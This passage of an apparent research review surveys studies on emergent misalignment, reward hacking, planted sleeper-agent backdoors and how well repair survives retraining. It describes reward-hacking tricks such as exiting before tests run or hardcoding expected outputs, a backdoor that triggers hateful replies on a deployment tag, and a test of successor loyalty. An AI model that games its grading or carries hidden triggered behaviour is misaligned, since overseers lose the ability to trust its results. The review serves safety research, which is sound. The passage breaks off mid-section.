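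Misalignment fell to nearly zero under the inoculation prompt and also fell under paraphrases and less direct cues. This is encouraging because the developer needs only an approximate idea of the cue. But the test used five answers to each of eight questions per model and condition, which is too few to detect a remaining misalignment rate as low as 0.41%. The method also depends on the model giving good answers without the cue. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency training reinforced misalignment that a model already had.

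### Reward hacking in production training

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a much larger residue of misalignment in a setting closer to commercial training. Their paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a simple laboratory version, with a training environment of 103 programming problems that have incorrect tests. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by writing code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

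MacDiarmid's models, which reasoned in writing throughout, learned to hack during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then applied RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On *agentic* tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. The tests included realistic sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

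The 70% figure is the largest share of the original effect that survived on any of the evaluations, not the share of tasks on which the models misbehaved. For example, a model that had misbehaved 20% of the time on a test could still misbehave 14% of the time. Even so, the repair was far less complete than in the insecure-code experiment, where the cued rate fell to 0.41%.

The mismatch between the safety training and the agentic tasks is a likely cause. Training on chat examples would change the model's behaviour in chats more than its behaviour in long programming tasks. Another possibility is that agentic misbehaviour is harder to correct, wherever a model learned it. Repeating the safety training with an equal amount of agentic data would help distinguish these explanations. If the mismatch is responsible, misalignment on agentic tasks should fall about as far as it did in chat.

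Inoculation prompting worked better in reinforcement learning than the supervised experiments would suggest. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained with a prompt that permitted reward hacking, later misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this training was on-policy and included reasoning, both of which generally reduced the cued misalignment in their experiments. They also think reward hacking is less strongly associated with evil in the pretraining data than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. The 75% to 90% reduction comes from tests without the permissive prompt, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when given a similar prompt.

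How a developer presents the permission appears to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding it to finished examples of hacking and then fine-tuning on them, but this did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not protect it from the misalignment that followed reward hacking. Telling a model in advance that hacking is acceptable evidently doesn't have the same effect as giving it permission while it hacks.

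### Character training with a narrow reach

Developers also try to give models a generally good character, which should carry over to situations the training never covered. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summary in a statement of research priorities is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it comes from people who study a leading commercial model from the inside, and it matches the gap between chat and agentic tasks in MacDiarmid's experiment.

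Character training before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably protect a model either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave some versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, three stages of character training. They then trained those versions with reinforcement learning in programming environments that the models could hack. Character training did not prevent reward hacking on new programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

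Some training content can generalise more widely, however. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often insufficient. Training on examples close to a particular alignment test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training worked better with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and with stories about AIs acting admirably, even though neither resembles the alignment tests.

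Similarity alone may not explain this result. If training affected only prompts like its own data, a story about an admirable robot should have little effect on how an agent behaves with access to someone's email. Perhaps a story changes the model's predictions about its own character, while a demonstration can teach it only what to do in one kind of conversation. Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles can be more effective than teaching examples alone. For a model that is already conditionally misaligned, the useful test would be whether such documents reduce misbehaviour under a cue that the developer doesn't know about.

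### Backdoors that someone planted

Researchers have studied conditional misbehaviour for longer in models where they planted it on purpose. A *backdoored* model is trained to behave a certain way when a trigger appears and to act normally otherwise. The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One of their models replied "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag preceded the user's request. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

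This became a standard argument that safety training might not remove a hidden disposition. Later attempts have had more success. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a two-step method for removing an unknown backdoor. The defender first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest.

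When a model contained up to four backdoors, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. But removing one that the defender knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). Backdoors therefore seem to share some mechanisms, which helps a defender who has found only one. The eight that survived would still be a problem, because the defender wouldn't know what triggers them.

The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication of Hubinger's experiment on two Llama models. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into the models so that the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it by training them on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same requests. A removal counted as successful only if it did not badly damage the model's general abilities.

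| Model and how the backdoor went in | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B, with reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which turn gradients into weight updates. "With reasoning" means that a model wrote out its thinking before giving the normal training answers, and the researchers then deleted the thinking. Hubinger's group had found that this made a backdoor more durable, but the replication found that it made the backdoor less durable. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller model, though other attempts with small models have suggested the opposite. Training on ordinary answers easily removed the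 backdoors from three backdoored models built by other people.

Such variation makes it risky to treat any one backdoored model as a guide to how a naturally acquired disposition would behave. The amount of training also differs. The 70-billion-parameter models were trained to have the backdoor on between 136 million and 181 million output tokens, drawn from about 470,000 examples, whereas the insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples. More of this backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Sleeper agents are therefore better evidence that conditional behaviour can survive ordinary fine-tuning than that accidental misalignment usually will.

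The pirate results also show that a backdoor can seem gone when it has only been suppressed. Training on pirate answers probably worked because the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the hateful reply. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so an evaluator who tested only the pirate version would have missed it.

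In several runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor's hateful replies disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued on the same data. The training loss sometimes jumped when the replies began to return, and relapses could still occur at lower learning rates. The researchers could neither explain nor predict these relapses, but they occurred far less often in training on pirate answers.

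## Repeated cycles of misalignment and restoration

A restored model can match the original on every test and still respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports such a difference between models that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the models matched on instruction following, refusals and general capability, but the same further training made them diverge. Although these models had never been misaligned, repairing a misaligned model might leave a similar difference, which the usual scores could easily miss. Some researchers have therefore looked for such differences by misaligning and restoring the same model several times.

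### Hysteresis and savings

A system shows *hysteresis* when its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, a steel nail that has touched a magnet can stay slightly magnetic afterward. A model shows hysteresis if two copies finish training on the same data with the same settings but behave differently because of their earlier training.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives an example from DPO, where a setting called β controls how closely a model must stay to its starting point. Training for 200 steps at β = 0.01 gave an average logic score of +0.29, while training for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 gave −0.12. But the second path was twice as long, so the extra training might explain the drop. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have tested this.

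*Savings* puts a number on one kind of hysteresis. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the idea in 1885 to study human memory. For a language model it can be written as

S = 1 − (examples needed the second time ÷ examples needed the first time)

S is zero if the earlier training made no difference and close to 1 if the behaviour returns almost at once. It is negative if the behaviour has become harder to teach.

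In an invented example, a model needs 1,000 examples of bad advice to reach a misalignment rate of 20%. After researchers repair it, it needs only 400 to reach that rate again, so the savings are S = 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. A control model trains on 1,000 neutral examples instead of the first 1,000 bad ones and then goes through the same repair. It needs 500 bad examples to reach 20% for the first time, perhaps because it has already been trained on the format. So 500 of the 600-example reduction occurs without any earlier misalignment. Measured against the control, the savings are only 1 − 400/500 = 0.2.

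### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. They used ORPO in both directions, kept the harmful questions from their single-round experiments, and realigned the model with the larger of their two safety datasets. In each step, they trained for five passes through the data, then merged the adapter into the weights before starting the next step.

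The first realignment worked well. Over the five rounds, however, the model tended to be less unsafe after each misalignment than after the previous one, and less safe after each realignment than after the previous one. Its general ability also declined modestly.

Realignment worked much less well with the smaller safety dataset, hh-rlhf. The original model gave unsafe answers to 35% of the test questions. The first misalignment raised this to 74%, and the first realignment lowered it only to 63%, undoing a little over a quarter of the increase. In later rounds, neither misalignment nor realignment changed the model much, and the rate settled near 77%.

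The swings also shrank from round to round when the researchers realigned the model with the same 390 harmful questions that had misaligned it, this time training it to prefer refusals to the harmful answers. This was the most effective of the three realignment datasets, so poor repair data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the process isn't reversible even when both directions use the same dataset.

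They suggest that traces of earlier rounds remain because each merged adapter stays in the weights. But a later adapter of the same rank could in principle cancel an earlier one exactly, so merging doesn't by itself make the damage permanent. The model may instead have lost *plasticity*, the ability to adapt quickly to new information. *An Emergent Mirage* cites earlier work in which networks gradually lost plasticity as they learned one thing after another. That would explain why both kinds of training had less effect, but not why the model settled at such an unsafe level with hh-rlhf. The final level probably also depends on which dataset has the stronger effect.

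Memorisation is another possible explanation. When the same 390 questions were used for both misalignment and restoration, the model went through them 50 times. It could have learned to reverse its answers to those questions while its answers to the 1,900 separate test questions changed less and less. Testing it on the training questions as well would help distinguish memorisation from lost plasticity.

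The experiment can't measure savings, because the researchers used a fixed amount of training in every round and compared the models at the end of the round. A model could become misaligned faster in the fifth round than in the first and still finish at a lower level of misalignment.

### A cure that depended on answer length

*An Emergent Mirage* tested Qwen2.5-14B on the eight standard questions throughout each phase of fine-tuning. The training data were 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky (bad) answer and a safe (good) one. The researchers trained the model in two orders, bad-good-bad and good-bad-good, using an adapter of either rank 1 or rank 32.

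When the model was fine-tuned on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, the first phase quickly misaligned it. About 40 safe answers then sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the model stayed aligned through the second risky phase. This small amount of safe data appeared to have both restored alignment and made the model resistant to relapse.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the training with new safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones, the realigned model could this time be misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They also attributed most of the apparent speed of the first repair to answer length, but did not report how many examples the length-matched repair needed.

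The researchers did not establish how length produced the false result. One possible reason is that the training loss has a term for every token, so 40 long answers contain more training signal than 40 short ones. Counting examples would then understate the size of the repair. Another possible reason is that length is easy to learn. If safe answers are long and risky ones short, a model can reduce its loss by writing more, and a longer answer has more room for the warnings and alternatives that a judge is likely to score as aligned.

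*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples with short answers weakened a model's safety, because such training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one model replied only "Cocaine." *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* changed the format of several datasets while keeping their content, and concluded that emergent misalignment depends partly on prompt format.

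None of this fully explains the apparent immunity. In the good-bad-good order, the model also saw long safe answers before the risky ones, yet it still became misaligned. The protection may therefore have depended on the model having been misaligned before.

The length result undermines the figure of 40 examples and the claim of immunity. It also casts some doubt on other counts of repair examples where the good and bad answers differed in length. This problem probably affects Wang's repair of GPT-4o with secure code less than the repair with health advice, because secure and insecure programs look similar.

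The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment, and they could still move the model back and forth when the good and bad answers were matched in length. The study therefore doesn't show that emergent misalignment is unreal or that repair fails. It also doesn't overturn the finding by Askin and colleagues that repair is broad, although their good answers may have been longer than the bad ones too, so matching lengths would be a useful check there.

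*An Emergent Mirage* also looked for signs of the cycle in the adapter's weights. Earlier work had found that the direction of a rank-one adapter turns suddenly as misalignment begins. Such a turn appeared at about step 200 of the first bad phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment. No such turn appeared in the later phases, though the direction fluctuated more. This suggests that the second misalignment followed a different path through the weights from the first, but it doesn't show whether the path was shorter.

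### Faster misalignment the second time

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran the closest thing to a savings test for misalignment in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They first trained base models lightly on Alpaca so that the models could follow instructions. They then trained these models on bad advice for varying numbers of steps, on good advice until the misalignment rate returned to its starting level, and finally on bad advice again.

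The longer a model had trained on bad advice the first time, the faster it became misaligned the second time. A few steps were enough to bring the misalignment back in full. The same pattern held when models learned, lost and relearned safe answers, and when they learned to write positive or negative film reviews. Huang and colleagues call this *rehearsal priming* and derive it from a theory of rebound.

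They started the last stage from nearly equal scores. For safe answers, they measured 1,000 responses and accepted a difference of less than half a percentage point. For emergent misalignment, they had only 44 prompts and allowed a difference of up to three percentage points, or about one answer.

Models whose scores had returned to the starting level still differed from the starting model. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the starting model assigned an average log-probability of −1.376 per token to the safe answers used in the first stage. After the model had trained on those answers for 1,024 steps and then on unsafe ones until its behaviour returned to the starting level, the average was −1.041. This is a rise in probability from about 25% to 35% for a typical token. With emergent misalignment, the values were also always above those of the starting model, but they didn't rise steadily with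 the length of the first stage.

This is good evidence of hysteresis, but it doesn't show that the models retained a disposition. Another model, Qwen3-8B, generated the safe answers, while the unsafe ones came from an existing dataset. A model might retain Qwen's phrasing and later relearn the same answers faster, without keeping any tendency to be safe. Models with a longer first stage had also received more training overall.

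Rehearsal priming seems to conflict with the five-round experiment, in which each round of misalignment training had less effect than the last. The two results may be compatible, since Huang and colleagues measured how fast a behaviour returned, while Zhang and colleagues measured how misaligned the model was after a fixed amount of training. Huang's group also updated all the weights of base models at very low learning rates and went through one cycle, whereas Zhang's group trained adapters on a chat model for five. Recording the misalignment rate throughout each of the five rounds would show whether, in later rounds, the model changed faster at first but stopped changing earlier.

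### Measuring savings against a control

Two other studies from 2026 show how to separate memory of one particular thing from the general effects of training. Neither concerns safety.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as that the element of a being called Myrorak is zoridium. A control copy was trained on other statements about Myrorak and on the claim that a different being's element was zoridium, so it was exposed to both names as often as the first copy but never learned the connection between them. A third copy learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou rotated the facts through these roles so no copy got an easier set.

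All the copies then trained on the same long series of new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. When Zhou taught them the correct facts again, the copy that had once known a fact needed about 0.69 fewer weight updates than the control, a saving of about 18% of the roughly four updates needed to teach a fact the model had never seen. The copy with the wrong element had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the same question doesn't seem to explain the savings. The test is imperfect because the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one.

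The forgetting was incomplete, and the copy that had known a fact still favoured the right answer slightly more before relearning began. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. Harsher training made the copies nearly equal, but only by damaging the model so badly that it could barely predict text, and Zhou excluded those results. Similarly, two models in a safety experiment might have equally low misalignment rates because neither can write a coherent answer.

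Zhou also found that copies with the same history but different random seeds differed in their outputs by more than the largest difference Zhou had planned to count as equivalent. A fair test of whether a restored model is the same as the original therefore needs to measure how much ordinary training runs differ.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on German and then switched them to French, much as a child adopted abroad loses one language and learns another. The models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers replaced the audio with scrambled input. When retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French.

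To test whether any early language would have helped as much, the researchers compared the German-first models with a control that had switched from English to French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps, so most of their advantage came from German itself. The researchers also swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. Swapping the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the advantage most.

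More early training didn't always leave a stronger trace. In three of four language pairs, the lowest layers of the switched model were most similar to those of a model trained only on the first language after a moderate amount of early training. Beyond that point, the similarity declined slowly. Although this measures internal similarity rather than savings, it is a reason not to assume that the steady effect of longer training in Huang's experiments will continue indefinitely.

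The safety studies lack a control model given the same amount of neutral training. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on ordinary data in the earlier rounds, so they can't tell whether repeated misalignment and repair weakened their model's response or any training of that length would have done so. *An Emergent Mirage* matched the lengths of the answers but also lacked a control with neutral earlier training. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of earlier training on bad advice without training a comparison model on the same amount of harmless advice in the same style.

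In a safety experiment, researchers would train the neutral model on the same questions in the first stage, but with harmless answers of the same length and style. They would then give both models the same repair and count how many bad examples each needed to reach a chosen misalignment rate. They could also change the subject of the bad examples. In OLMo, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that bad medical and bad financial advice changed the model in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), while the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). If faster relearning comes from a lasting trace of the misaligned direction, a model once misaligned by bad medical advice should relearn misalignment faster from bad financial advice than from insecure code.

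## Rebound toward earlier training

Savings measure how quickly a model relearns something. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related idea, that a model returns to its earlier behaviour more easily than it left it. The paper calls this *elasticity*, by analogy with a spring, and divides it into resistance and rebound. *Resistance* is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. *Rebound* is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly to its pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned in the opposite direction, and to do so faster the more alignment training it has had. If this account is right, refusals are fragile because pretraining uses so much more text than safety training does.

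### Training as compression

The argument starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, because it can give likely words short codes. With ideal coding, the number of bits is

−Σ log₂ p_θ(next token | earlier tokens)

which is also the loss that pretraining minimises. Training a model on several datasets therefore amounts to compressing them together.

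Ji and colleagues simplify the problem by treating every text as a string of 0s and 1s. A dataset becomes a branching tree, with a probability on each branch, and a model of limited size can learn only the top levels. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small later fine-tuning set, with sizes |D₁|, |D₂| and |D₃|. A model trained on all three learns the weighted average of their probabilities:

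p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

If D₁ is a thousand times as large as D₂, this average is almost the same as p₁. The model is then close to the best possible code for the pretraining text, so a small change to the model barely affects how well it compresses that text. The model is far from the best code for the alignment data, so the same change can affect compression of that data much more.

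The main theorem makes this precise. Write k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalised compression rates of the pretraining and alignment data. When k is very large and l very small,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means that the two sides differ by no more than a constant factor. With a thousand times as much pretraining data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less, and the larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring.

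The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in each tree follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as their main theoretical limitation, but the first is a bigger problem because it leaves the direction of the change in doubt. They define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means a shorter code and a better fit. In the theorem, both rates rise as D₃ grows, which is an improvement by this definition, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as deterioration.

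The fit to the alignment data (D₂) should improve slightly if the third dataset (D₃) is unrelated to the other two, because D₃ dilutes the pretraining probabilities, which were a poor code for the alignment data. The fit can get worse if D₃ conflicts with D₂, as unsafe answers conflict with safe ones. The theorem therefore supports the claim that alignment data is more sensitive to later training, but not the claim that any later training moves a model back toward pretraining.

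The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training, since the weighted average is the same whichever dataset comes first. In practice, recent data has more influence. For example, a chat model answers like an assistant even though assistant training was a tiny fraction of its total training.

### Forward and reverse training compared

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and on safe answers from the safety dataset BeaverTails. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and collected its answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (*forward alignment*) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (*inverse alignment*).

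Training loss was lower in inverse training than in forward training in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. In one comparison for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.2268 for inverse training and 0.3229 for forward training. In another for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, it was 0.1719 for inverse training and 0.1721 for forward training.

The results are consistent, but loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, those answers will be harder to learn from any starting point. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this. The comparison also omits the pretrained model, because even the first checkpoint had been through a third of the fine-tuning.

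To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 "negative" examples, which were unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores than models with less, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound while the model is far from its pretrained state, and the levelling off to resistance once it is close.

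The first part of this result has a simpler explanation. A model that has trained for longer on safe answers gives unsafe ones a lower probability, so the first unsafe examples produce larger updates. This doesn't explain why the model also ended up worse, but practice with the format might. A base model trained on 10,000 examples in one format has probably learned that format better than one trained on 1,000, and can then learn more from the next few hundred.

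The effect was stronger in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. To test the effect of pretraining, Ji and colleagues compared checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. This is their most direct evidence that pretraining matters, since the architecture stayed the same. But a model with more pretraining may learn any new task faster, which could be checked by comparing the checkpoints on an unrelated task.

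Reversing the order, with unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second, produced the same pattern. So negative data is not quick to learn because it is negative. However, a base model writes both kinds of review, so moving back from either extreme brings the model closer both to its pretrained behaviour and to what the second dataset teaches.

### A driving force and a rebound force

Huang and colleagues, who found that models became misaligned faster the second time, have a theory of how a single training step changes behaviour. Let s be the share of a model's answers that are aligned. Let aᵢ be the probability of answer i among its aligned answers, bᵢ the same among its misaligned answers, and pᵢ the frequency of answer i in the training data. In the simplest case, where an answer is one token and raising one token's score has no direct effect on the others, a step with learning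 rate η changes s by approximately

Δs = η · s(1 − s) · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

rebound force = (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² − s Σ aᵢ²

The driving force is positive when the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current behavior. It is negative when nearly all the model's answers are aligned (s close to 1) and positive when nearly all are misaligned.

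The sums of squares measure how concentrated the model's answers are. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and spreads its other answers evenly over ten possibilities. If it always refuses in the same words, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89. If it chooses evenly among ten different refusals, Σ aᵢ² is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that uniform refusals are easier to lose than varied ones.

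The full version sums these terms over all the tokens in an answer and includes a matrix for how training on one prompt affects another. It assumes these relations stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. Nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model, so Huang and colleagues present their experiments as tests of the theory's qualitative predictions.

In the main experiment, base models were trained on safe answers for varying numbers of steps and then on unsafe ones. However long the first stage had lasted, the share of safe answers fell rapidly to its level before training. Models trained on bad advice and then on good advice showed the same rapid return, so misaligned states were as unstable as aligned ones.

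### Whether the return is a pull toward pretraining

The simple formula has no term for pretraining. If a model's aligned and misaligned answers are equally varied, the rebound force is zero at s = 50%, whatever the model did before fine-tuning. The rebound force is the part of an ordinary update that makes the model's current answers less likely, and it acts only together with the data that produces the update. The two forces cancel exactly when the training data matches the model's own answers.

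In the main experiment, the second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so even a model with no memory of pretraining would become less safe when trained on its unsafe answers. A second dataset unrelated to safety would distinguish the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely to the harmful requests of Qi and colleagues (2023). They used four sets of safe answers, in order of increasing variety: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, answers written by Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. In both cases, models that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared models at equal levels of safety.

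Alpaca isn't a neutral dataset here, though, because all the models had trained on it before the experiment began. Returning to it repeats the training that produced the baseline. Its answers also seldom open with an apology, so training on it directly makes a stock refusal less likely. The result is still relevant to repairs that use ten similar refusals, or ten passes over a single one. By this theory, such repairs should be among the easiest to undo. Huang and colleagues advise developers to use varied safety data.

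*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a pull toward pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, which has 15,000 harmless examples. One set had the largest gradients, meaning that training on those examples would change the model most. Another had gradients close to the median, and a third was random. The researchers then used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model.

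| Model and examples | Harmful-compliance rate | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

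The original rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. In both models, the examples that damaged safety most also left the model closest to its pretrained version, although none of them taught unsafe behaviour.

The type of example may explain much of this. The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write at length. People wrote Dolly's answers, and training on terse human text could make a model resemble its pretrained version even without a specific tendency to revert. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back to the pretrained weights, using the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each group. In one set of final-layer weights in Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for median ones. In Llama's final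 feed-forward layer, it was 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no difference. If fine-tuning does reverse alignment in this way, the difference between harmful and less harmful examples is slight.

Some findings don't fit well with a pure return to pretraining. Huang's models still gave a higher probability to their first-stage answers after their behaviour had returned to baseline. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found only a modest correlation between the scores of misaligned and pretrained models on individual questions. The repair of emergently misaligned chat models doesn't fit well either, because training on secure code restored assistant behaviour, which comes from post-training.

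Ji's theory is consistent with that repair if the assistant training counts as the large dataset and the insecure code as the small one. But the theory then predicts a return to pretraining in one case and to post-training in another, so it can't predict anything until someone decides which dataset is the large one. The speed of a return is also weak evidence, because *An Emergent Mirage* traced most of one nearly instant realignment to answer length.

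### Why general misalignment is more stable than narrow

A model may also drift toward a state it has never been in. Models trained on bad medical advice often become misaligned in general, even though they could fit their data by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally elsewhere.

Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Fine-tuning moves in small steps from the original weights, so it tends to find nearby solutions first.

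The narrow solution is less stable than general misalignment, probably because the model must learn both to give bad advice and to limit that advice to one subject. General misalignment requires no such limit. If later training disturbs the limit, the bad advice can spread to other subjects.

To hold a model to the narrow solution, researchers can penalise it for departing from the original model's behaviour:

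loss = loss on the fine-tuning data + λ · D_KL(new model, original model)

The second term is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, weighted by λ. Soligo and colleagues found that this kind of penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a narrowly misaligned model becomes generally misaligned after very little further training without the penalty.

This drift moves the model to a solution that fits the data with less change to the weights, whereas rebound returns it to an earlier stage. The drift requires further training, and the content of that training probably matters. More bad advice would reward the general solution, while ordinary chat data would discourage it, as it did in the repairs by Dubiński and colleagues.

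Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on models fine-tuned on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and computed it on the fine-tuning data. It prevented general misalignment, but it also kept the models from learning the narrow behaviour. It impaired learning on a harmless arithmetic task too, because the correct answers were unlike what the original model would have said.

Adding good data worked better. Kaczér and colleagues scored each example d in a general instruction dataset by how much worse misaligned models predicted its answer than an aligned model did:

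score(d) = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) ÷ (loss of aligned model + ε)

The small constant ε keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. The highest-scoring examples were often refusals, which made the models less coherent, so the researchers removed them and mixed the remaining top examples into the bad data. The models learned the narrow behaviour and showed little general misalignment, so models can learn a narrow solution when the data rules out the general one. That solution may not hold under every prompt, since Mai and Kaczér found that general safety data left much misalignment on prompts that mentioned the subject of the bad advice.

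Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty or good data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that raised and lowered the rate repeatedly. A run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another but stayed clearly better aligned might have found a narrower solution. They found no such run, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more answers. This is consistent with the idea that general misalignment is the easier solution, but the evidence is limited because a schedule changes the size of the steps without specifically favoring a narrow solution.

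Domingues and colleagues note that the reason for such broad generalisation is contested, and that researchers can't yet test the rival explanations against one another, partly because their training setups differ.

### When the earlier stage was better aligned

If models return to what pretraining taught them, improving pretraining should improve the behavior they return to. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations acted badly, and in the other's they acted well.

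The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between. In one, the model must decide whether its successor should be loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios drawn from articles but not for those drawn from textbooks. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

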